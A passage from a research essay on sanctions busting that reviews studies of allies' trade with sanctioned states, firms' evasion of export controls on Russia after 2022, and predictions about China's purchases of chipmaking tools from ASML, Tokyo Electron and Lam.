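| Ally of the United States | More busting | No clear difference | Exports to the target above normal |
| Ally of the target | More busting | Trade below normal | No increase |
| Weak relative to the United States | Less busting (2012) | No clear difference | Slightly more busting |
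| Democracy, where the target is one too | More busting (2012) | Trade below normal | Trade below normal |
| In a military dispute with the target | Less busting (2012) | Mostly no difference | No clear difference |

The disagreement about US allies is sharpest for the Cold War. Early's 2009 finding uses only data from 1950 to 1990, a period in which Golub finds no sign that allies traded more with targets than normal. In those years, countries with a US pact traded about 53% more with the eventual target even without sanctions, and a researcher could mistake that ordinary difference for busting. The two also measure different things. Early asks whether a country became one of the target's major suppliers or customers, while Golub estimates a typical effect across thousands of pairs. If Britain and Japan greatly increased their trade with a target while most other allies slightly reduced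 theirs, Early would find busting and Golub might find nothing.

The timing doesn't fit well with Early's explanation that allies use the alliance as political cover. The United States presumably valued its alliances most when it faced the Soviet Union, so it should have been least willing to punish an ally over trade then. Golub raises the possibility, without testing it, that allies needed the alliance less once the Soviet threat had gone and had fewer reasons to follow American policy. That explanation fits the pattern better.

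Golub's results are evidence against the idea that allies help a sanctioned country by trading more with it. Before 1992, a pact with the target was associated with about 44% more trade in normal years but only about 16% more under American sanctions. When the model also allows for worldwide changes from year to year, that drop shrinks to about 2% and is no longer statistically significant, so the results don't show that allies deserted the target. But the target's allies didn't trade significantly more than usual under sanctions, either before 1992 or afterward. Golub measures only trade, so the results don't cover a patron that sends money or weapons, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba.

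Relative American strength did not prevent busting in either period. After the Cold War, weaker countries busted slightly more. Halving a third party's strength was associated with about 4% more exports to sanctioned countries, though this effect disappears in one of the alternative specifications. Strength is measured by an index of military and economic size, which doesn't capture how much a country's firms sell to American customers or rely on American banks, so the result doesn't show whether threats against individual companies work. Eric Lorber, writing in the same *Cato Unbound* debate as Early, says the United States has used its financial and technological power to isolate Iran and Russia since 2005, a year before Golub's data end.

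A third party's trade dependence on the target made no clear difference on its own either. Golub takes this as evidence against the idea that business shifts to the target's most dependent partners. But dependence is measured as the share of the third party's trade that goes to the target, while the target's firms care about how much the third party can supply. The Bahamas depended heavily on trade with Libya but was far too small to replace the United States as a trading partner.

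### What these trade figures leave out

Golub's "third states" include every country except the United States, even those that joined the sanctions. Allies that took part would normally have cut their trade, which lowers the average for allies. The 38% may therefore understate sanctions busting by allies that stayed out.

Trade statistics also record exports by the country they leave, regardless of who owns the seller. The lecture notes describe a 2015 study by Barry and Kleinberg, who argue that firms in sanctioning countries move investment to third countries that bust the sanctions so they can keep doing business with the target from there. Some of the extra exports from American allies may therefore have come from subsidiaries of American companies.

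Most of the targets were minor markets for American allies. After 1991, an ally did more than 10% of its trade with the target in only 640 of about 144,000 observations, so the studies contain very little evidence about what allies do when the target is one of their largest customers. The studies also measure the total value of all goods traded, which could rise even if an ally stopped selling the few machines the target most needs, as long as it sold the target enough extra cars.

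For these reasons, the cross-national evidence is a weak guide to any one product. It gives some reason to expect allies to export more to a sanctioned country than they otherwise would, but the effect could be much larger or smaller for a specialised technology or a very large market.

### Which organisations keep their members in line?

Early and Robert Spice asked whether international organisations can stop their members from busting sanctions. Their study, which Early summarises in Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success* (2014), covered five organisations and 164 sanctions episodes from 1950 to 2002. They expected small organisations to do better, because small organisations can watch their members more closely and their members are more likely to agree about the target.

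When the European Union or the Arab League imposed sanctions, its members were much less likely to bust them. The United Nations and the two large regional bodies for the Americas and Africa had no such effect. The contrast was greatest for the EU, whose members were significantly more likely than other countries to bust sanctions when the EU had not imposed sanctions itself. In Early's example, several EU countries had been busting American sanctions on Iran, and the sanctions began to seriously damage the Iranian economy only when the EU joined in.

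The study compares only two small organisations with three large ones, and these differ in many ways besides size. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. The EU tends to adopt sanctions when its members already agree on them, and governments that agree would probably have restrained their traders somewhat anyway. For the UN, the bias might go in the opposite direction. According to *Sanctions-Busting, Material Power, and Institutional Support for Economic Sanctions*, senders may seek institutional backing because they expect busting, especially when a rival of theirs is allied with the target. If the hardest cases go to the UN, it will look less effective than it is. It still seems reasonable to conclude that a UN vote is poor protection against busting, and that agreement among a smaller group of countries whose firms could supply the target protects better.

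### How busting affects success

For years, most studies found no link between outside help for a target and whether sanctions worked, though Lektzian and Souva did find one in 2007. These studies used a variable from Hufbauer and his colleagues that recorded only whether the target received significant help from a black knight at any point in a sanctions episode. In 2010, McLean and Whang looked instead at the target's leading trade partners. They found that sanctions were more likely to succeed if the target's pre-sanctions partners cut their trade with it. But the arrival of new leading partners had no detectable effect, which counts against the view that sanctions busting undermines sanctions.

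Early objects that all these measures are fixed for the whole episode. A target might have a generous patron for only two years of a twenty-year embargo, and it would be recorded as if the help had lasted all twenty. In his 2011 article, he measured the timing and amount of help year by year for 96 episodes of American sanctions. According to *Why Black Knights Only Break Sanctions When Traders Join In*, PoliSciData's summary of the article, the old black-knight variable still had no effect on its own, but sanctions did much worse when political patrons and commercial busters were active together.

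The book gives the effects of trade and aid separately. In his essay for Cato Unbound, Early reports that a single trade-based buster makes American sanctions 30% less likely to succeed in a given year, and makes the US government 7% more likely to give up, meaning that it lifts the sanctions without getting what it wanted. An increase in aid of about $230 million makes success about 9% less likely and giving up 41% more likely. A similar fall in aid makes success 9% more likely and giving up 30% less likely.

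Early doesn't say whether the 30% is a proportion or a number of percentage points, but it can hardly be percentage points. American sanctions succeed about a third of the time over their whole course, and those that fail last almost nine years on average, so the chance of success in any one year must usually be far below 30%.

To see what a 30% reduction would mean over time, suppose sanctions had a 5% chance of succeeding each year, and so a 40% chance of succeeding within ten years. A buster that was active throughout would lower the yearly chance to 3.5% and the ten-year chance to 30%. This example ignores the possibility that the sender gives up. It also assumes that the yearly chance is constant, whereas Early finds that without busting a target is most likely to give in after four to ten years. The drop from 40% to 30% is a large effect for one trading partner. But on these numbers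 the sanctions would probably fail with or without the buster, so Early's description of outside support as "often decisive" seems a bit strong if it refers to a single country.

The effect might also be smaller than it looks. A target whose economy is growing will buy more from everyone and can hold out longer, so trade and resistance may rise together without either causing the other. Traders also have more reason to invest in new routes to a target when they expect the sanctions to last, so the sanctions' poor prospects may attract busting as well as result from it. Early's yearly measures show more clearly than the old variable when the help arrived, but they can't fully rule out these explanations.

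South Africa shows that sanctions can succeed despite extensive busting. Early's rule classifies Britain, Italy, Japan and West Germany as trade-based busters in that case, yet Hufbauer and his colleagues count the American sanctions as a success. Early replies that the government might have given in sooner without the extra trade. Busting could therefore do significant harm by delaying success even when it doesn't prevent it, but nobody can observe how long apartheid would have lasted without the busting.

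A further difficulty is that governments choose when to impose sanctions. According to the lecture notes, Bapat and Kwon (2015) argue that a sender has little leverage if it trades very little with the target, but its own firms are unlikely to comply if it trades a great deal. Targets in both situations have good reason to ignore a threat, so these are the cases in which the sender has to impose sanctions. Targets that expect sanctions to work tend to concede before they are imposed, and those cases don't appear in datasets of imposed sanctions.

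Busting may also affect which cases enter the data. A target confident of finding other suppliers has less reason to concede to a threat, so the data would over-represent targets with good alternatives. But a sender that foresees heavy busting may decide against sanctions, which would remove some of the worst cases. Without data on threats and on sanctions that governments considered and dropped, it is hard to know which effect is larger, or whether 30% is too high or too low for a sender still deciding what to do.

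## What did firms in neutral countries do when exports to Russia were restricted?

Records of trade under the restrictions on Russia are better than the trade totals that Early and Golub used, which don't show which firms exported the goods. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and 38 other countries restricted exports to Russia of about 2,100 kinds of product, more than a third of all customs categories. India, Vietnam, Mexico and Pakistan declined to join. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *To Comply or Not to Comply*, obtained records of individual shipments from these four countries between 2021 and the third quarter of 2023, and looked up who owned each exporter.

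They sorted the exporters into domestic firms, subsidiaries of multinationals from sanctioning countries, and subsidiaries of other multinationals. A South Korean company's factory in Vietnam, for example, belongs to the second group, because South Korea restricted exports to Russia and Vietnam did not. The war disrupted all trade with Russia, so a fall in exports of a sanctioned product proves little by itself. For each group of firms, Li and colleagues therefore compared sanctioned products with other products, before and after the invasion. Leaving out some controls, their model is

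exports = *β* × after × sanctioned + product effect + quarter effect + error

"After" equals 1 once the war has begun, and "sanctioned" equals 1 for a restricted product, so *β* is the extra change in exports of restricted products. Multinationals from sanctioning countries cut these exports by 34% more than their exports of other products. Domestic firms raised their exports of restricted products by 36%, and multinationals from other countries raised theirs by 6%.

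The directions of these estimates are more reliable than their sizes. Exports are measured on a scale that behaves like a logarithm but allows zeros, and the data contain many zeros. For multinationals from sanctioning countries, only about 6% of observations include a price, which suggests that most products had no sales in most quarters. On this scale, the estimated percentage depends partly on how many products a group of firms started or stopped selling, and on whether the data are in dollars or thousands of dollars.

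The 34% and 36% changes don't cancel out, because domestic firms sold much more in total. For every $100 increase in the neutral countries' exports of sanctioned products, domestic firms' exports rose by $146 and those of multinationals from sanctioning countries fell by $51.

### Why the multinationals complied

American export rules apply to goods wherever they are, so a subsidiary in Mumbai that uses American technology needs a licence just as its parent does. Domestic firms that use the same technology are in principle bound by the same rules, but a multinational has assets and staff in the countries that enforce them. In this case the subsidiaries cut their direct sales to Russia, which counts against one explanation of the earlier statistics, that companies from sanctioning countries use subsidiaries abroad to keep selling to the target. But the subsidiaries sold more of the sanctioned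 products to countries friendly with Russia, and some of those goods may have gone on to Russia.

Most of them also lost little by giving up Russia. The 300 such subsidiaries in India had each sold Russia an average of about $3.3 million of goods before the war. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if the sanctioned country provided a third of its revenue.

Domestic firms' responses differed in a way that fits the theory. Firms that sold more of their output to sanctioning countries reduced their exports of sanctioned goods to Russia, presumably because they had more to lose from a penalty. These exports increased among firms that bought more of their inputs from sanctioning countries. The threat of losing Western supplies evidently didn't deter them, and they could resell those supplies.

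Penalties were rare. In the four countries, 993 firms imported a sanctioned product from a sanctioning country and exported the same kind of product to Russia after the war began. Not all of them will have broken a rule. Over the same period the United States put 6 firms from these countries on the Entity List for Russia-related violations, and 35 on a Treasury list of firms whose assets are frozen.

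According to the Cato Institute's research brief on the study, Russia's total imports of sanctioned products fell by 22%, and would have fallen by 76% if all firms in neutral countries had complied as fully as the multinationals from sanctioning countries did. A fall that large would require Chinese exporters to comply, and the shipment records don't cover China, so the 76% is better read as an indication of how much the sanctions depend on neutral countries than as a forecast.

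### Which countries became involved

O'Shea, Allison and colleagues (2023), in *Illuminating the Role of Third-Country Jurisdictions in Sanctions Evasion and Avoidance (SEA)*, studied thirteen countries in the first year of the war: Armenia, Cyprus, Czechia, Georgia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Serbia, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the UAE. A government's support for the sanctions correlated with its geopolitical alignment. Countries were more likely to be involved in getting round the sanctions if their economies depended on Russia and their businesses had both an interest in the trade and the capacity for it, meaning large financial, shipping, logistics and professional-services sectors. Involvement also depended on ease of movement for Russian citizens and on the sanctioning countries' ability to enforce their rules in a given industry.

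This is close to Early's profile of a sanctions buster, and the description of Dubai in the 1990s would fit it well. But O'Shea and colleagues describe some of these factors as causal, which a scoping study can't show. They chose countries that already had substantial Russian links, so they have no comparison group without such links. Much of their evidence comes from news reports, and journalists look hardest in places with a reputation for this kind of business. Thirteen countries are also too few to separate the effects of traits that tend to occur together, such as a busy port and a large banking sector. The list is a sensible guide to where to look, but the shipment records are stronger evidence of what firms do.

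### Rerouted goods and real substitutes

A neutral country can replace a sanctioned product by passing on one made elsewhere or making its own version. Most trade statistics don't separate the two, but Russian customs officers record both where a shipment came from and where the goods were made. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) uses these records up to December 2023.

They found that direct imports fell by 55% on average when the supplier's country had sanctioned the product, compared with imports that nobody had sanctioned. By the end of 2023 the fall was 72%. Imports of sanctioned products from ten countries on good terms with Russia, including China, Turkey and the UAE, rose by about 140%. Nearly all of that increase was goods made outside the country that shipped them, and about two-thirds of it originated in sanctioning countries. Li and colleagues found something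 similar in their four countries, where rerouting accounted for 69% of the increase in domestic firms' sanctioned exports.

The balance between making substitutes and reselling the original goods varies by product. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) follows 50 types of "common high priority" (CHP) goods, which the sanctioning countries consider critical to Russia's war effort. In 2021 Russia bought its static converters, which change one form of electric current into another, about equally from China and the sanctioning countries. By 2025 China supplied 95% of them. Hong Kong took over the market for processors, and Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that most of those chips still came from manufacturers in the sanctioning countries. Chinese firms could make the converters themselves, but for many processors traders had to obtain the original product.

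### How much still arrived

Russia continued to receive restricted goods, but most researchers find that the supply shrank. Korhonen and Simola (2024), *High-priority battlefield items and television sets*, compares monthly sales to Russia of machinery and electronics in the sanctioned categories in 2021 and 2023. Sales from sanctioning countries fell from about $2.4 billion to $0.3 billion, while sales from other countries rose from $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion. That increase replaced $0.8 billion of the $2.1 billion lost, so total sales fell by 27%.

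Estimates differ much more for the most sensitive goods. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), from the Kyiv School of Economics' research arm, KSE Institute, found that Russia's imports of "priority battlefield goods" in the first ten months of 2023 were only 10% lower than before the sanctions.

| Source | Goods | Change in Russia's imports |
|---|---|---|
| Korhonen and Simola | Sanctioned machinery and electronics | Down 27%, 2021 to 2023 |
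| Egorov and colleagues | All sanctioned products, compared with others | Down 27% on average to the end of 2023 |
| Egorov and colleagues | Critical weapons components, compared with others | No significant fall |
| KSE Institute | Priority battlefield goods | Down 10%, first ten months of 2023 compared with before the sanctions |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | 50 war-critical types of goods | Down by more than half for an extended period |

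The studies probably disagree partly because they use different trade records. Risinger and Hilgenstock rely on what exporting countries report, and those countries have a reason to hide sales to Russia. Egorov and colleagues use Russia's own customs data, which should capture more of what arrives. The war also greatly increased Russia's demand for weapons components, so imports can hold steady and still fall well short of what the army wants.

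In *Working Around Sanctions*, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) compared quantities product by product and found that by 2023 neutral countries had fully made up the loss for 37% of sanctioned products, but for 73% of a list of strategic products found in Russian weapons or needed to make them. Full replacement was therefore more common for the goods that the sanctioning countries most wanted to withhold, probably because Russia also wanted them most and put more money and effort into getting them.

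The shortfall in other goods still hurt Russian firms. Egorov and colleagues found that firms which had imported later-sanctioned products before the war lost about 14% of their revenue relative to similar firms. In science and technology, the loss was closer to 18%. Output also fell across the most exposed industries, so competitors didn't make up the difference. Because these losses are relative, the Russian economy as a whole could still have grown.

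### What Russia paid

Export restrictions can raise the prices a buyer pays without stopping it from getting everything it needs. Li and colleagues found that domestic firms in the four neutral countries raised their prices for sanctioned products by about 15% relative to other products. They report no such rise for multinationals, but their estimate for multinationals from sanctioning countries is about 17% and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

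Chinese sellers raised their prices far more for Russia than for other buyers. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) covers exports to Russia from many countries. Chinese export prices to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*. Fortune (2025), citing the same study, reported that Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13% fewer. Each one therefore cost about twice as much.

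Egorov and colleagues, however, found no extra rise in the average price per kilogram of sanctioned products. Both findings can be right. Before the war, according to Emlinger and Lefebvre, goods from sanctioning countries cost on average 78% more than the same type of goods from other countries. Suppose a Russian factory paid $178 for a German part in 2021, when a Chinese one cost $100. If the Chinese price rises by 87% and the factory switches to the Chinese part, it pays $187. The average price has risen only 5%, but the factory is paying nearly double what the Chinese part cost in 2021, for a part that is probably of lower quality than the German one.

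Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that Russia's import prices rose by 13% on average for the same product from the same country, and by 122% for strategic products. They attribute about 3 percentage points of the average increase to shipping and insurance, and most of the rest to wider profit margins, as one would expect when Western competitors leave. Outside the strategic list, they found no difference in price increases between sanctioned and unsanctioned products, so part of the general increase may reflect the risk of dealing with a country at war and under financial sanctions.

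Russia is also in a weak bargaining position. China supplied 36% of Russia's imports in 2025, but Russia took only 2.7% of China's exports, according to figures from Russia's Gaidar Institute in The Moscow Times (2026).

Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that in 2025 Russia paid China about 300% more than China's other customers did for the 50 war-critical types of goods, or four times the price. Russia's premium over world prices, across all its suppliers, stayed below 50% for most of the war. The two figures differ partly because they use different benchmarks. If China's other customers pay $10 for a part that costs $30 on the world market, and Russia pays China $40, the premium is 300% by the first measure and 33% by the second. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, so the sanctions can't account for all of it.

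Chips were among the goods with the smallest premiums on purchases from China, which seems surprising for the items at the top of the list. One possible explanation is that a customs category can combine chips worth a few cents with chips worth hundreds of dollars. If Russia bought more of the cheap ones, the average price would hide a large markup on the others. Chips may also be easy to get because so many traders can sell them.

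### Did threats against banks and traders reduce the flow?

In December 2023 the United States authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's military industry. If the threat had frightened banks away, deals should have become harder to arrange and prices should have risen. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the premium on Chinese goods. The premium kept climbing into 2025, but it had already doubled quickly in 2023, before the sanctions were authorised.

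Evidence on quantities would be more useful, but the detailed studies of Russia's imports end in 2023, when the threat to the banks had barely begun. In *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia*, Funke and Wende (2025) simulated a three-country economy in which targeted sanctions on third parties reduced Russia's imports of critical technology. That result depends on firms responding to such threats as the model assumes. The best evidence on how real firms respond is still the finding of Li and colleagues that exporters with more business in sanctioning countries were more careful. This finding supports threats against such firms, but gives much less reason to expect threats to work on traders who sell nothing in the West.

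Governments have kept adding measures against intermediaries. But KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026) describes the overall structure of the sanctions as largely unchanged in August 2026, and European governments were still reluctant to impose major sanctions on China because they feared retaliation.

### Components and machines

A standard chip needs no further support from its manufacturer once it leaves the factory. Manufacturers make millions of identical chips, distributors stock them worldwide, and any engineer with the data sheet can use one. A manufacturer may therefore comply fully with export restrictions and still have no control over where its chips end up. Ukrainian authorities regularly find Western components in Russian weapons.

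The owner of a complex machine usually depends on its maker to install, calibrate and repair it, and to supply parts that no one else makes. A trader can deliver the machine but usually can't send the maker's engineers. The maker is often a large multinational from a sanctioning country, and in the four neutral countries, firms of this kind cut their exports to Russia the most. In a survey of over 1,800 Russian firms that Egorov and colleagues cite, 17% reported trouble importing or servicing essential machinery in the first year of the war. Rerouting, which provided most of Russia's replacement supplies up to 2023, is therefore much less useful for such machines, and the buyer needs a different maker.

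Firms in neutral countries sometimes sold Russia their own substitutes for the restricted goods. Computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal parts to precise shapes, are the only group on the war-critical list that Russia now imports in larger amounts than before the controls. Nearly all of them used to come from sanctioning countries. China makes its own, and Russia bought those at a premium that reached about 300% in 2025. The Chinese machines may be less precise, but their manufacturers will service them.

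Technical complexity alone is a poor guide to which imports a country can replace. Heli Simola of the Bank of Finland found that Russian industry had failed to replace imports of simple cables but had succeeded with fairly complex transmitting equipment, as bne IntelliNews reported. Simola had earlier found that Russia's imports of chipmaking machines even rose after the sanctions. The increase shows that a machine isn't out of reach just because it is used to make chips, but it doesn't show that Russia obtained advanced tools, because the category includes many kinds of equipment, old and new. The number of companies able to build an equivalent machine, and willing to keep it running, probably matters more than the machine's complexity.

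## What does the theory predict about China's demand for chipmaking tools?

Makers of chipmaking tools have much more to lose in China than most exporters had in Russia, so we first need to establish how much China buys.

### How much China buys

China spent $38 billion with the five big toolmakers in fiscal 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. China's share of their revenue rose from about 25% to 39%. These figures imply that sales to everyone else fell by roughly $9 billion, or 13%. Chinese orders were especially valuable to the toolmakers because they grew while other customers were cutting back. State-owned buyers provided 69% of the China revenue.

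Chinese demand has held up since then. The Chinese technology outlet 芯智讯 reported in *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026) that SEMI, the industry's trade association, puts China's tool purchases from all suppliers at $49.6 billion in 2024 and $49.3 billion in 2025, or about 37% of the world total. But the toolmakers now depend less on China than they did.

| Toolmaker | China's share of sales, earlier | China's share of sales, latest |
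|---|---|---|
| ASML | 36% in 2024 | About 20% expected for 2026 |
| Tokyo Electron | 50% in the second quarter of 2024 | 27% in January–March 2026 |
| Lam Research | 43% in July–September 2025 | 35% in July–September 2026 |

A single quarter's sales are a poor guide to China's demand. China's share of Lam's revenue was only 26% in the quarter to June 2026, before it rebounded to 35%, or $2.89 billion (EconoTimes, *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue*, 2026). Its share of Tokyo Electron's revenue was still 40% in July–September 2025 (*Tokyo Electron raises full-year guidance after strong Q2 results*).

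A falling share can also hide fairly steady sales. In January 2026, ASML expected to sell €34–39 billion of products and services that year, about 20% of it to China. By October it expected €44–45 billion, as the Chinese finance site 金融界 reported in *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高* (2026). The Chinese share was still about 20%, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. That comes to roughly €9 billion, compared with about €10 billion in 2024. China's share of ASML's sales fell by almost half in two years, but the sales themselves fell by little more than a tenth. (Some reports give China's share of machine sales alone, which Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* puts at 41% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. ASML's 20% also covers servicing and upgrades, so the two series don't join up.)

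### Why the purchases rose

A chipmaking tool lasts for years, so a factory that expects a ban can buy early. As an invented example, suppose a factory will need a tool in two years, and buying it now would cost an extra $12 million in interest, storage and ageing. If a ban would cost the factory $200 million in profit, buying early is worthwhile when the chance of a ban is above 6%. Cheap state loans that cut the extra cost to $4 million would lower that threshold to 2%.

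ASML's sales look at first like a clear case of this. Its China revenue shot up around the time that export rules tightened, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. The Select Committee gives China's share of the lithography machines that ASML sold, counted by number:

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry DUV (an older type, with no water between lens and wafer) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
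| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

After the Dutch government stopped sales of ASML's best immersion models in late 2023, Chinese orders for two of them dropped to zero. Orders for a less advanced model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Chinese factories could still buy it to make older kinds of chip, although it can also make 7 nm chips. The committee regards this as stockpiling. But China's share of dry machines, which no country-wide control covered, also rose a great deal. That rise looks more like ordinary factory building, helped by weak demand elsewhere.

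If stockpiling had been the main cause, purchases should have collapsed once the factories had what they needed. In October 2025 ASML warned that its China sales would fall significantly in 2026. GuruFocus' *ASML beats order estimates but warns of sharp China slowdown* reports that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, called this normalisation, not a sign of stockpiling. ASML has an interest in describing it that way, since talk of stockpiling invites tighter rules. Still, the fall from €10 billion to €9 billion is small. Stockpiling probably affected when Chinese factories bought and which models they chose more than the total they bought, though the worldwide boom of 2026 may be offsetting some of the slump that would otherwise have followed.

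State money makes demand less sensitive to price. Besides the roughly $100 billion in the main state chip fund, the Select Committee cites an estimate of $73 billion in direct state funding between 2014 and 2021. A state-owned chipmaker may still want to make money, but the state also wants the factory for strategic reasons and can cover losses that would deter a private buyer. China's 2015 industrial plan, which predates the controls, set targets for making its own lithography machines, so Chinese factories would have bought many tools in these years even without US restrictions.

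Much of the spending also goes on capacity for older chips, which are widely used in cars, industrial equipment and weapons. The country-wide controls don't cover most of the tools for making these chips. In July, ASML (2026) said that the extra Chinese demand came mainly from makers of logic chips (the kind that process data) serving the domestic market. Chinese chipmakers also have more to spend. China's chip exports reached $257 billion in the first eight months of 2026, about double those of a year earlier, according to customs data that Zhang cites. The average price per unit rose by 96%, so the number of chips exported grew by only about 4%. Higher prices give chipmakers a reason to expand that is unrelated to sanctions.

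Early's theory begins with scarcity, which explains China's purchases only when a factory can no longer get a tool from its preferred supplier. The theory offers no particular explanation for a Chinese car-chip factory's legal purchase of an American etching tool.

### How China differs from Iran, Cuba and Russia

The most obvious difference between China and earlier sanctions targets is the size of its market. Golub's data contain hardly any cases in which the target accounted for more than a tenth of an ally's trade. ASML gets about a fifth of its sales from China, and the latest figures for Tokyo Electron and Lam are higher. China can therefore threaten to take future orders elsewhere, which gives it bargaining power that Iran and Cuba lacked. Russia paid Chinese sellers large markups partly because its business mattered so little to them. China is the toolmakers' biggest market, so they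 may gain more from sales volume than from high prices if they stay.

There are also very few sellers of chipmaking tools. Early expects a target's firms to settle on a few partners out of many, but Chinese chipmakers had only a few to choose from. Their large purchases from Dutch and Japanese companies are therefore not evidence of sanctions busting. New sellers can't enter the market as easily as a trading company could open an office in Dubai. Even ASML gets its lenses and mirrors from a single German company, Carl Zeiss SMT. The Select Committee notes that ASML has told investors that without them it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business".

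The main third parties have partly joined the controls. Early's method sorts countries into those that busted a set of sanctions and those that didn't. This doesn't work for the Netherlands, which imposes controls on some ASML machines and is a third party for others, so a useful test has to look at particular products and buyers.

The controls are meant to deny China chipmaking tools, so Chinese chipmakers can't wait for a concession to end them. They have good reason to expect tighter rules, so they have a stronger case for buying early and funding domestic toolmakers. If a foreign seller believes its Chinese customers will replace it within ten years whatever it does, it has less of a long-term relationship to protect and more reason to sell while it can.

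With these changes, the theory yields five predictions that evidence could contradict.

### Prediction 1: Profit explains the sales better than political sympathy

The American toolmaker Lam got 35% of its revenue from China in its latest quarter. The Select Committee found that between 2022 and 2024 all five toolmakers, three of them American, more than doubled the share of their worldwide revenue that came from Chinese state-owned companies. These sales are hard to explain by political sympathy, which would lead companies from countries friendly to China to sell the most and American companies to hold back even where the law let them sell. It would count against the prediction if toolmakers regularly turned down legal and profitable Chinese orders, or if an allied government paid its companies to supply China at a loss.

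Governments' behavior is harder to explain. A realist can fairly point out that the Dutch government blocked EUV, the technology with the greatest strategic value, although ASML would have profited from selling it. But ASML had never shipped an EUV machine to China, so in 2019 the government took away only a future market, whereas the MATCH Act would take away business that ASML already has. In November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill's restrictions go "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

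This is what Early would expect of a government with a valuable exporter to protect. But a government might object just as strongly to a foreign law that claimed authority over its companies, even if the law cost them nothing. One could separate the two motives by checking whether the Dutch and Japanese governments accept American requests more readily for products that earn little in China.

### Prediction 2: Technically capable allies gain the most

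In Early's statistics, large, open economies near the target are the likely sanctions busters. For chipmaking tools, the ability to make a comparable machine should matter far more than distance or openness to trade, and nearly all the companies with that ability are based in countries allied with the United States.

The prediction covers only the gains that the controls cause. These should go mainly to Japan's Tokyo Electron and much less to ASML, which has no American rival in lithography whose sales it could take over.

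Total sales can't show whether the prediction is right. The five largest Japanese makers of chip equipment sold ¥1.47 trillion of it to China in the year to March 2026, 12% less than the year before. The three that make tools for processing wafers, including Tokyo Electron, sold nearly 20% less, while sales rose by about 20% at Advantest, which makes testing equipment (齐, 2026, *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%*). The American controls could still have helped Tokyo Electron, because Chinese toolmakers were taking business from every foreign company at the time and its sales might otherwise have fallen further. The right comparison is with American companies' sales of the same kinds of tool to the same kinds of buyer. If Tokyo Electron did no better than Lam or Applied Materials on that measure, that would be evidence against the prediction.

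### Prediction 3: Backfilling appears where rules differ and products substitute for one another

A foreign company can take an American company's lost sale only if its own government allows the sale and its machine does the same job. The theory therefore predicts where this backfilling should and shouldn't occur.

| Product and buyer | Can a third-party company sell when an American one can't? | Is there a substitute for an American tool? | Expected result |
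|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines, any Chinese buyer | No | No American maker | No sales |
| NXT:1980i immersion machines, factories for older chips | No rule stops the sale | No American maker | A gap in denial, but no backfilling |
| General-purpose etching and deposition tools, Entity List companies | In many cases | Often | Backfilling |
| The same tools, unlisted companies | Both can sell | Often | Ordinary competition |

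The third row matters most, and the next section examines sales to these restricted companies. The other rows serve as comparisons, as unsanctioned products did in the research on Russia. Tokyo Electron's product range allows another comparison, because the company also makes machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals and develop the pattern afterwards, which even Applied Materials, one of the most diversified toolmakers, doesn't offer. If Tokyo Electron's sales of these machines to restricted companies grew as fast as its sales of etching tools, the cause would probably be growth at those companies, since no American rule on etching tools could have created the demand for coating machines.

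The controls may also push Chinese chipmakers away from American tools they can still legally buy. American rules stop Americans from servicing machines at restricted factories without a licence, and a rival usually can't maintain another company's machine. A Chinese chipmaker that fears being put on the Entity List therefore has reason to choose a Japanese tool now. A study that looked only at sales to listed companies would leave out these purchases.

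### Prediction 4: Non-aligned countries that make no tools serve as routes or assembly sites

A country with a good port and no toolmakers can pass on spare parts or used machines to China, as Dubai did with goods for Iran, but it can't design a new etching tool or keep a factory full of them running. Such countries should therefore matter as places to divert goods through and as places where foreign companies manufacture, but very little as independent suppliers.

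Trade statistics could easily make a third country look responsible for sales that a foreign company controls. When the United States widened its foreign direct product rule in December 2024, the tools it covered included some made in Malaysia, South Korea and Israel, in some cases by subsidiaries of American, Japanese and Dutch companies, as the Select Committee describes. Of these three countries, only Malaysia is non-aligned, since South Korea and Israel are American partners. A machine that an American company assembles in Malaysia and ships to Shanghai counts as a Malaysian export, so a researcher using Early's rule might classify Malaysia as a sanctions buster even though the decisions and the technology came from California.

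We therefore need data on who owns the exporter to tell an assembly site from a new supplier. Li and colleagues had such data for their study of Russia. The prediction would fail if a company from such a country sold China a comparable machine of its own design and could maintain it without help from the established toolmakers.

### Prediction 5: The incentive weakens when other buyers absorb the capacity or penalties become credible

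In the invented example from earlier, a firm stood to make $200 million from a sale that might bring a $2 billion penalty, so it would sell if the chance of a penalty was below 10%. That assumed the firm had spare capacity. If its factories are full, a machine sent to the target is one that another customer doesn't get. Let *d* be the share of the machines that would otherwise find another buyer, and suppose that selling all of them elsewhere would earn $180 million. The firm then sells to the target if

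$200 million − *d* × $180 million > *p* × $2 billion,

where *p* is again the chance of a penalty. With no other buyers, the break-even chance is still 10%. If half the machines could go elsewhere, it falls to 5.5%, and if all of them could, to 1%. The firm with an ally's protection, which put the chance of a penalty at 2%, would now turn the order down.

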